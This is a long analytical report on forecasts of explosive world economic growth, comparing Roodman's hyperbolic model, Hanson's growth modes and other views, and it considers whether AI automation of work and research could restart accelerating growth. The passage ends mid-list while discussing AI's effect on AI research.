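Roodman's forecast starts from 2019 output, so we can now compare it with seven years of figures. The next table compares world growth with the path that leads to an explosion in 2047, calculated from the hyperbolic equation with Roodman's B of 0.552. The growth figures up to 2024 are from the IMF's April tables. The 2025 figure and the 2026 forecast are from its October outlook, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

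| Year | Actual growth | Growth on the path to 2047 | Actual output (2019 = 100) | Output on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% | 6.9% | 97 | 107 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 104 | 114 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 108 | 123 |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 111 | 133 |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 8.1% | 115 | 143 |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.5% | 119 | 155 |
| 2026 | 3.1% | 8.9% | 123 | 169 |

Growth was slower than on the path in every year, including 2021, when economies were rebounding from the pandemic. Output in 2026 is only at the level the path reached in 2022.

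The pandemic explains little of this gap. If the world economy had grown by 3.3% in both 2020 and 2021, its average for 2018 and 2019, output in 2026 would be 26% above the 2019 level instead of 23%, while the path requires 69%. A war in the Middle East that kept oil above $100 a barrel also slowed growth in 2026, although investment in AI offset some of the damage. Adding a percentage point to that year's growth would barely narrow the gap. According to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*, the October outlook describes a world economy that is neither simply slowing nor accelerating.

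Output this low isn't decisive evidence against the model, though. A calculation from Roodman's estimates shows that chance alone would leave output this low or lower about one time in six, and error in the estimated parameters makes that more likely still. But the odds are that high only because the model assumes very large shocks. Actual growth stayed between 3.1% and 3.8% from 2022 to 2026, so both its low level and its steadiness are evidence against the model.

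If we restart the forecast in 2026 without re-estimating any parameters, the median explosion moves to about 2051, and the equation implies 7.3% growth for 2026. The explosion is only three years closer after seven years. At this rate, each further year of 3% growth would delay it by about seven months. Re-estimating B with the new data would probably delay it further, as the figures for 2010 and 2019 did.

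Davidson's corrected forecasts are much harder to test, because with growth at 3.5% in 2020 and B at 0.55, the hyperbolic path reaches only 4.0% by 2026. Actual growth was lower than that too, but a pandemic and an oil shock are enough to hide an acceleration of half a percentage point. Growth since 2019 is strong evidence against the rates that Roodman's fit gives for the present, but only weak evidence against a slow acceleration from today's rate. Davidson wrote in 2021 that people who expected growth to stay between 1% and 3% for the next decade or so should consider explosive growth by 2100 less likely than even the growth multiplier suggests. World growth averaged about 3.4% a year from 2022 to 2026, slightly above that range.

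### Could the statistics be missing the growth?

The 7% figure would look better if official statistics understated recent growth. Statisticians measure real growth by removing the effect of rising prices, which they estimate by comparing what the same goods cost in different years, but a new product has no earlier price. Nobody in 2000 could buy a modern smartphone at any price, so one could argue that its price has since fallen from infinity to a few hundred dollars. If price indexes counted such falls in full, measured growth would be higher.

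Davidson replied to this suggestion in 2021 that new goods also complicated measurement in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Correcting for them might therefore not raise recent growth relative to earlier growth, which is the comparison that matters for Roodman's model. His impression was also that economists' estimates of how much people would pay for free services such as email and social media are too small to make a huge difference to GDP growth.

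The size of the gap supports him. If output had really grown by 7% a year between 2000 and 2019, instead of the 3.7% in Roodman's figures, the 2019 statistics would have left out goods worth about 80% of the output they counted. Even De Long's fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods adds only 0.7 percentage points a year. Raising the figures for recent output wouldn't simply close the gap either, because the equation predicts faster growth for a larger economy.

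If growth has been mismeasured and the true rate is 4.5% rather than 3.5%, the remaining-time formula brings the explosion about 12 years closer, but most of Davidson's correction remains.

### Is the slow period temporary?

A better reply is that slow periods end. If the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from the longer trend, as Roodman thinks possible, anyone who starts a forecast from today's growth rate is wrongly treating a slump as permanent. The growth multiplier model is an extreme case, because in it the effect of a slow period never fades.

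Davidson largely accepts the point. He calls Roodman's predictions too aggressive, but he considers those of the growth multiplier overly conservative because growth is likely to return somewhat to the longer trend. A more realistic model would let the effect of a slow period fade gradually, but he didn't build one. He would give the corrected dates more weight when forecasting from the historical record alone, especially for the next few decades, but he doesn't claim that his corrections make Roodman's model better.

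A compromise starting rate of 5%, roughly the geometric mean of 3.5% and 7%, puts the explosion 36 years away, in 2056. This is an illustration, because we can't tell from the data how far growth has fallen below its trend or how quickly it will recover.

The length of the slow period is a reason not to expect a quick recovery. World growth rose to about 5% around 1960, then fell, and has since stayed below the rates that super-exponential models predict. Growth in income per person in the richest economies has been below the predicted rates since about 1900. These periods of 60 and 120 years are short compared with the 12,000 years of data, but long compared with the 28 years before the explosion in Roodman's median forecast.

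A late recovery would also have to be very sudden. Suppose growth stays at 3% until 2050 and then returns at once to the rate that Roodman's equation gives for that level of output. Growth would jump to about 11%, and the explosion would follow around 2067. So if the slowdown is temporary, an explosion could still happen this century, but something would have to more than triple the world's growth rate.

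### Why the model can't date advanced AI

People most often suggest advanced AI as the cause of explosive growth, and some have tried to use the growth forecast to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They argue that if the historical record implies 30% growth by about 2043, and advanced AI is the only plausible way to get it, then advanced AI should arrive by about then.

Davidson rejects this argument because it assumes what it is supposed to predict. In his view, a feedback loop between people and ideas drove the acceleration, and it broke when rising output stopped increasing the population. Advanced AI could restore the loop, with AI systems taking the place of the extra people, so forecasting when advanced AI will arrive means forecasting when the loop will restart. But Roodman's model is fitted to a record in which the loop was mostly working, and its date assumes that the loop is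 working now. The model might help estimate how long growth would take to become explosive after the loop restarts, but it can't be used to estimate when that restart will happen.

Davidson acknowledges a technical reply. Roodman's one-variable model doesn't include population, and his fuller model can produce hyperbolic growth with a constant population if the other feedback loops are strong enough. But if they were that strong, growth should have kept accelerating over the last hundred years, so this reply makes the recent record harder to explain.

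Even if we knew when AI would restore the loop, the historical value of B might not describe what followed, because AI systems can be copied, unlike people, and need chips and electricity rather than food and housing. How fast growth sped up would depend on what it costs to run an AI system compared with supporting a person, how hard it is to make AI more capable, how quickly research by AI runs into diminishing returns, and whether people are willing to hand over their work. Population and output figures since 10,000 BCE contain no information about these factors.

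Davidson still thinks the uncorrected model's 7% may be a better guide to how fast the world economy could grow if the population were as large as the economy could support. On this reading, the gap between 7% and actual growth partly measures how much growth is lost because the loop is broken, and doesn't mean that 7% growth is due to return.

The objection also applies to the corrected dates, because the growth multiplier extrapolates from past growth without modeling what would cause the next acceleration. Its median of 2093 is therefore no evidence that advanced AI is far away. Davidson says an AI-driven acceleration could come sooner, and more suddenly, than even Roodman's original model predicts.

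## Is the record one smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps?

Roodman's equation treats twelve thousand years of growth as a single process. The rival view divides history into a few eras, such as hunting, farming and industry, and holds that growth was roughly steady within each era and sped up only in the rare transitions between them. Both sides accept that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than before, as Holden Karnofsky notes in *A note on historical economic growth*. They disagree about whether this rise continued an old acceleration or broke with the past. If it was a break, a curve fitted to the years on both sides of it is a poor basis for forecasting growth.

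### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known formula for growth as a few separate jumps comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, last revised December 2000). The paper uses De Long's output series from 10,000 BCE onwards and adds two older population estimates, the earlier of which is about 10,000 people 2 million years ago.

A growth mode is a long period of roughly constant exponential growth. Hanson's simplest model adds several modes together:

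Y = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Here D is a mode's doubling time and c is its size when t is zero. All the modes exist from the beginning, but the faster ones start tiny. The economy's growth rate is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. It stays near the old rate until a faster mode makes up a noticeable part of the economy, then climbs and levels off near the faster mode's rate.

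Hanson chose the constants that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts the same in any century. In Korotayev and Malkov's fit, by contrast, the last few decades dominated.

Four modes fitted well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no familiar era. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried combining an old mode, x, and a new mode, y, as

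(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. The higher a is, the more sudden the transition. Hanson interprets a high value as competition between the modes, such as farmers and hunters wanting the same land. A low value suggests that the modes complement each other, as when better farming frees workers for industry.

| Mode | Doubling time (plain sum) | Largest from (plain sum) | Doubling time (with a) | Largest from (with a) | a |
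|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson's plain sum has an average error of 1.8%, and the version with the parameter *a*, which he prefers, has an average error of 1.7%. His best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

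In the preferred version of Hanson's model, the industrial revolution is hardly a jump. A calculation from his estimates shows growth taking about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to its new rate, and it was only halfway there in 2020. This implies world growth of nearly 6% in 2026, while the IMF expects 3.1%. Part of the gap between those rates comes from Hanson's data, in which output rose 37-fold in the twentieth century, about twice as much as in standard figures. De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods would account for that twofold difference, but it is too small to explain the whole gap in growth rates. The plain sum implies growth of about 4.7%, which is closer to the recent record.

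### When the next mode would arrive

Hanson assumed that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows beforehand and how much growth then speeds up. In his preferred version, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. He also counted an older mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled roughly every 34 million years. If growth speeds up by the same factor as in one of these three past transitions, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

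The dates depend on which version he used and on what he assumed would stay the same from one mode to the next.

| Version | What stays the same | Dates based on earlier economic modes | Date based on brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Growth in world output due to each mode | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| With a | Growth in world output due to each mode | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| With a | Each mode's own doublings while it is the largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

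Three of these dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. The speed is also uncertain, because the plain sum fits almost as well and gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson also tested the method using only data up to 1900. The plain sum then predicted a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The preferred version predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time for industry was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

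Hanson's public forecasts have also varied. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a faster mode within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Econlib (2004) quotes him as expecting it within about seventy years, with output doubling every seven to sixteen days. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he returned to "a century or so" and a doubling time of a month or less.

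### A pattern drawn from two transitions

If Hanson is right that the length of each mode is a random draw from an unchanging distribution, the next draw is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the two past draws. The dates 2067 and 2075 look precise because those two draws happened to be close together. Including brain growth widens the range to 2120 and raises the chance that the next draw falls within the range to one in two, but Hanson says that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

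The hunting mode's growth rate is also based on very little data, just three population figures: 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, half a million in 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. These imply doubling times of about 220,000 and 250,000 years for the two intervals, which looks like steady exponential growth. But Roodman found an arithmetic error in the middle figure. With the corrected value of 9.65 million, the population would have grown nearly a thousandfold and then shrunk by more than half.

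### Garfinkel's test on preindustrial data

The two readings differ most about the period before the industrial revolution, when the smooth reading implies that growth was already accelerating. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for this acceleration by testing Kremer's hypothesis that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

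Garfinkel estimated the scale effect, B, from population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1700. The confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 (plain exponential growth) but excludes Kremer's value of 1. When he extended the data step by step, the estimate didn't become clearly positive until the data reached about 1750.

Giving longer intervals more weight, as Kremer did, makes B clearly positive for most end dates. But most of that effect comes from one interval, 10,000 to 5,000 BCE, which roughly covers the beginning of farming. Without it, B is again hard to distinguish from zero for end dates before about the industrial revolution.

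Garfinkel argues that later data make B positive whether or not growth was hyperbolic, because the regression responds to any large and lasting rise in the growth rate. His example is an economy that doesn't grow at all before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year. In a variant of this example, output grows by 0.05% a year while it rises from 1 to 100, and by 2% a year while it rises from 100 to 10,000. Between the midpoints of the two eras, at 10 and 1,000, output rises 100-fold and the growth rate rises 40-fold. That corresponds to a B of 0.8, even though the growth rate is constant within each era.

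Roodman replied that forecasters need to know whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1, and Garfinkel's interval includes positive values such as 0.4. The test therefore weakens the case for the smooth reading but does not refute it. Roodman also pointed out that a sudden step in growth would leave a pattern in the errors of a hyperbolic fit, and that Kremer had checked for such patterns. This is a fair defence of Kremer, but the errors in Roodman's own fits show a pattern over time.

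Garfinkel gives his regressions little weight because the data are poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the smooth reading in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, accepted much of this criticism. In the usual figures, population grew faster from the year 1 to 1500 than over the preceding ten thousand years. If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times the usual estimate, that acceleration disappears.

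Garfinkel's preference for a break comes more from economic history. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much each person could produce. In addition, the industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technological progress. If a larger population were the main cause of faster progress, Britain would be an odd place for the industrial revolution to start. Kremer's point that ideas cross borders doesn't explain why the breakthrough was so local.

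### A hyperbola that begins in 1700

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, combines a smooth acceleration with a jump. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, fitted world population since 10,000 BCE with the equation

growth rate = (1/T)·(1 + N/N_B)

where N is population and T and N_B are constants. While N is far below N_B, growth is nearly exponential at the rate 1/T. When N is far above N_B, the growth rate is almost proportional to population, as in von Foerster's equation.

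One pair of constants, T = 2,800 years and N_B = 390 million people, fits the data until about 1700. (The abstract gives T as 2,080 years, but the other numbers in the paper are consistent with 2,800.) On this curve, growth is close to exponential until about 3000 BCE and then speeds up gradually, reaching infinity in the year 3130.

Fitting the years from 1700 to 2000 requires different constants, 593 years and 443 million people. The new curve reaches infinity in 2030. It crosses the earlier curve in 1693, at a population of about 580 million, where the equation's growth rate jumps from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. Someone who had fitted the earlier curve in 1690 with perfect data would have predicted an explosion 1,100 years after 2030.

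Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in line with population from 1700 to 2000. This correlation is weak evidence that these caused a change in 1693. Garfinkel, who also favours a break, says that coal hardly mattered to growth before the nineteenth century, and credits much of the earlier rise to expanding trade and American crops. The exponential phase before 3000 BCE is also doubtful, because the figures come from HYDE and their smoothness may come partly from the compilers' interpolation.

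After 2000, world population fell below the hyperbola. Yakovenko therefore replaced the hyperbola's rise to infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. World population had already reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures.

### When productivity began to rise in England

England has unusually good records of wages and population, and they allow a test that doesn't depend on guesses about ancient populations. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. On a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity rises:

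W = (1−α)·A·(Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how strongly wages fall as the number of workers grows. The Black Death helps to estimate α because it reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Once α is known, any change in wages that isn't due to population must come from productivity.

Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 population and wages were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population rose together. The full estimates put productivity growth at zero from 1250 to 1590, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

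A long period without growth followed by a clear start looks like a transition between eras, although the change began almost two centuries before the usual date of the industrial revolution and came in at least two stages. The early estimate of zero growth isn't strong evidence against Kremer because, as Bouscasse and colleagues note, the very slow progress his population figures imply for 1200 to 1500 is within the margin of error of their own estimate.

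Their explanation of the later period also supports a break. They attribute much of the rise in output growth during the industrial revolution to land becoming less important in production, as steam power replaced energy from plants and animals. Land's importance can't fall below zero, so this source of faster growth eventually runs out. Kremer's loop of people and ideas has no such limit, as long as more output keeps leading to more people.

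### The defence of a single equation

Roodman's model has four constants, while each version of Hanson's has eight. Extra constants improve the fit of almost any model, so Christiano argues that we should prefer Hanson's only if it fits much better. He also points out that growth sped up fairly continuously after 1500, when the data are better, and that three plain exponentials fit this period badly. Hanson's results support Christiano on this point, since Hanson needed either a fourth mode or a very low value of the parameter *a* to make the industrial transition slow enough.

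A few centuries of unusual growth also look small compared with a 46,000-fold rise in output. Roodman's model, when fitted to data ending in 1700, gave output as high as that of 1820 a probability of about one in ten, making it unusual but not extraordinary.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses growth in separate periods to predict when output would become infinite. Growth from the year 0 to 500 gives dates between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. These dates are close together given how much growth changed. But the figures for the first millennium are too uncertain for this agreement to be strong evidence of one smooth acceleration.

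Roodman also objects that a sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it means that industry always existed but was too small to notice. If industrial output doubled every 15 years and made up about half of all output in 1903, then before about 1440 industry produced less than one subsistence farmer did. Hanson suggests a more sensible mechanism, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density. Economists have also built models in which an industrial sector takes over once technology is good enough. These models can produce a transition, but they give no reason to expect the next one to resemble the last.

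Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and over very long periods the two readings are closer than they first appear. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate doubled 7.9 times between hunting and farming. Output doubled 7.6 times during the farming mode, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times between farming and industry. Averaged over whole modes, these figures give a B of about 0.9. If new modes kept arriving in this way, each would be much shorter than the last, and their total duration would be finite, as it is for a hyperbola. Hanson doubts that the sequence could continue for long before reaching physical limits.

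The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the same discussion, thinks even steady growth is made of small jumps. A new tool or a lower tariff raises output for a while, then its benefits run out. Growth looks smooth when such improvements come close together and appears to stall when they are far apart.

The English evidence and the recent steadiness of world growth make it hard to defend a single unchanging equation. But the data from before 1500 are too poor to show that growth was constant within each earlier era.

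### What each reading implies about timing

A smooth trend gives a fairly narrow range of dates because it fixes how far along the curve we are. Johansen and Sornette put the end of their trend at 2052, plus or minus 10 years. If growth instead comes in separate modes, the present one could last another decade or another few centuries, so it is more natural to estimate the chance of a transition in any one year.

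The estimated chance of another transition depends heavily on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in 2 million years would mean a chance of one in a million per year. Christiano prefers to count doublings, because change of every kind happens faster in a fast-growing economy. Hanson's preferred version has two transitions in about 26 doublings up to the year 2000, or one every 13 doublings. At today's growth rate, the world economy doubles about every 21 years, which makes the chance of a transition about 0.36% a year.

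The table compares this constant yearly chance, starting in 2026, with the rough range for Roodman's explosion date that allows for both random variation and parameter error. The last column illustrates the jumps reading and is not a forecast by Hanson.

| Probability that it has happened | Roodman's explosion date | Start of a new mode at 0.36% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2055 |
| 50% | 2047 | about 2220 |
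| 90% | 2063 | about 2660 |

The 0.36% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. A 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from about an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it, so the probability of a new mode within a century could be anything from 4% to 73%. Garfinkel thinks that, given two past jumps, it is more likely than not that there will be at least one more, though he doesn't say by when. Davidson similarly argues, without relying on either model, that we should give some probability to growth speeding up greatly again, because it has done so before and we don't fully understand why.

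A decade of ordinary growth is evidence against a smooth acceleration that should already have brought faster growth. If growth instead comes in jumps, with a constant chance of a transition each year, that decade only moves the expected date ten years later.

Smooth acceleration would also give more warning than a jump. With a B of 0.55, growth takes about 24 years to rise from 6% to 30%, so people would see the acceleration coming. In Hanson's illustration of a jump, a new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and within six years output grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous 2 million years.

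## Could AI restart the acceleration, and do models of AI give dates?

AI that can do people's work could restart the loop of people and ideas, because a richer economy can buy more machines even if its people don't have more children. Models of this idea mostly give the conditions under which growth would explode. Getting a date from them requires a separate assumption about when the necessary AI will arrive.

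### Machines as workers

Davidson starts from an extreme case in which a company announces robots that can do any human job more cheaply than a person. Firms can spend part of their output on more robots, so the labor supply again grows with output. More ideas raise output, the added output funds more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas. Growth accelerated the last time the labor supply grew with output, so Davidson expects it to accelerate again.

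He reaches a similar result with models that economists built to explain steady growth. In those models, extra capital soon loses its value because there are too few people to use it. Another billion laptops would add little to output without another billion users. If AI can replace both the laptop and its user, that limit disappears. In many of the models, this happens if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds 1, because some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can then completely replace any worker.

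Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe full automation of production as a case in which machines can replicate themselves. A short calculation shows how fast such an economy might grow. If output is proportional to the stock of machines, then

growth rate = s·q − δ

where s is the share of output invested, q is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With s at 25%, q at 1/3 and δ at 5%, growth is only 3.3% a year. For growth of 30%, q must be 1.4, so a machine has to produce its own cost in less than nine months. Full automation therefore isn't enough by itself for explosive growth. The machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce, and growth accelerates only if better technology keeps raising q.

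### A probability in two parts

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplies a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability of more than one-third that it then causes explosive growth. By "sufficiently advanced" he means AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use, so a system that only writes excellent software wouldn't qualify.

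The growth models bear only on the second probability. For the first, Davidson relied on other forecasts. In a survey published in 2017, AI practitioners put the probability of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on the question's framing. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report, put the probability of human-level AI by the same year at about 70%, and his own estimate from historical analogies was about 15%. Multiplying the lowest and highest of these figures by a one-third chance of explosive growth gives 5% and 23%. All these forecasts are at least five years old, and newer ones could change the result greatly without any change in the economics.

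### When automated research sustains itself

Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The return to research, which measures this balance, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, the return is 1/(1−φ), where φ is the effect of existing technology on new research.

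Bloom and colleagues' φ of −2.1 for the American economy gives a return of 0.32. If AI did all the research, and 1% better technology supplied 1% more research effort, that effort would improve technology by another 0.32%. This would lead to a further 0.10% improvement, so progress would slow down. With a return above 1, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

Several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if each is too weak to do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways these loops combine. Advances in one research field help others, as when better software helps design better chips and better chips run more software. Higher output also finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

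The formal test uses a matrix that lists how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies growth, is above 1 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

A simplified case with illustrative numbers needs no matrix. Suppose the return to research is 0.5 for software and 0.4 for chips, and a 1% improvement in either gives both 1% more AI research effort. Suppose also that a 1% gain in AI research capacity raises output, and therefore the research budget, by 0.2%.

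| Loops at work | Combined strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.5 | Slows down |
| Software and chips | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | Slows down |
| Software, chips and a growing budget | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | Accelerates |
| All three, with people still doing a tenth of the research | 1.08 × 0.9 = 0.97 | Slows down |

Neither field could sustain the acceleration alone. In the last row's scenario, a fixed number of human researchers do a tenth of the work, which is enough to stop the acceleration.

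In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, or infinite output, within six years of that automation. The result is therefore a waiting time, not a calendar date.

That waiting time is sensitive to the return to research. If AI does all software research and nothing else changes, the growth rate of software efficiency rises as a power of its level, with B equal to φ, and the remaining-time formula from the beginning of the report applies. If efficiency is initially tripling every year, the explosion is 2.7 years away when the return is 1.5, 5.5 years away when it is 1.2, and 19 years away when it is 1.05, but it never happens when the return is 1 or below.

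Estimates of whether these loops are strong enough still depend heavily on judgment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

All these calculations assume that more researchers always help, but extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this for the enormous numbers of researchers that automation would create, although its author still thinks an explosion is probable.

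### Tasks that stay human

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because an economy depends increasingly on whatever it does badly. In 2018, an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But as farming became more productive, food became cheap, and agriculture fell from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* includes a similar argument about electricity and the chemical industry, which transformed daily life without showing up much in American growth figures.

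Davidson answers that earlier technologies automated only some tasks, and that full automation would be different. The size of the difference depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a model by Charles Jones in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is only 0.2, so doing more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another.

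We can see the effect in a simple economy with many equally important tasks. If machines make a share m of the tasks free while every other task keeps its present workers, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−m))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). The next table uses a σ of 0.2.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
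|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 316 times |

The bottleneck objection is therefore very strong if displaced workers can't do the remaining jobs, and much weaker if they can. The last column rests on the optimistic assumption that displaced workers do their new jobs as well as anyone else, even when an accountant becomes a nurse.

Even in that column, each gain happens only once. Davidson reaches the same conclusion from a related model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while. In the simple economy, 30% growth would require machines to take over about 19% of the remaining human tasks every year. Charles Jones puts the historical rate at about 2% a year, which would give growth of 2.6%.

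The disagreement is largely about how general AI will be. Bayesian Investor expects it to be more general than Charles Jones does, and so expects the weak links to disappear sooner. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. But Davidson accepts that humans may keep doing some tasks, such as care work, because customers want a person to do them.

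Benjamin Jones adds that automating a task may not be enough to produce large gains. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't make journeys faster and may cause traffic jams. Large gains in transport would require much faster vehicles, which people or AI would have to invent.

Davidson replies that output could rise enormously without such inventions. Average output per person is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, which would take about 18 years of 30% growth. He adds that AI experts could be copied to give everyone excellent medical advice, teaching or therapy, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs.

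The example of the rich is only partly convincing, because much of what they buy is scarce, such as other people's time and homes in desirable places. AI won't create more land, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out. The argument about expertise is better, because large differences in pay suggest that skilled advice is in short supply. But Davidson concedes that such services would eventually become a smaller part of the economy as they became cheap.

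### Delays and physical limits

Benjamin Jones also thinks people underestimate what 30% growth means. He calculates that incomes would rise about a thousandfold in 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). American incomes today are only about a hundred times the level needed to avoid starvation. He rejects the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has already done so, from 0.3% to 3%. That multiple depends on the ancient growth rate, and if the rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold. He considers it secure that growth increased by about 3 percentage points, which is no precedent for an increase of nearly 30.

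Davidson grants that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient figures. But he imagines an economist in 1600 who dismisses 3% growth because it is unprecedented and turns out to be wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth for the same reason, though it doesn't show that such growth is likely, and Davidson doesn't claim that it does.

Very fast growth creates its own problems. An economy that doubles every two or three years must replace equipment and infrastructure almost as soon as they are built. Owners and workers who stand to lose from the changes will try to stop them, and Benjamin Jones notes that most people live in countries that haven't managed to adopt even existing technology. Research may also have to wait for construction, for example if an AI system's theories can be tested only with a larger particle collider.

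Davidson thinks the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge and that one willing country would be enough. Arithmetic supports the second point. If a country with a fifth of world output grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30% within five years. But sustaining 50% would be difficult. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, but he says he spent very little time on the question.

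Energy and materials may set a firmer limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls Davidson's report and a review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu useful thought experiments, but criticises their methods as limited. Both use a threshold of 30% annual growth. The paper cites the historian Ian Morris, who observes that even 3.5% annual growth would make the economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much of what it makes now. At 30% a year, the economy would reach that size in 13 years.

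One reply is that output measures value, so it can grow through better goods and services as well as larger quantities. Davidson also mentions bacteria, which can double in ten minutes under ideal conditions, as evidence that complex systems can grow very fast. But bacteria stop multiplying when their food runs out, so the example doesn't show that fast growth can last.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

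The best place to look for an early sign of the loop is AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute (the computing power used to build a model). Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.
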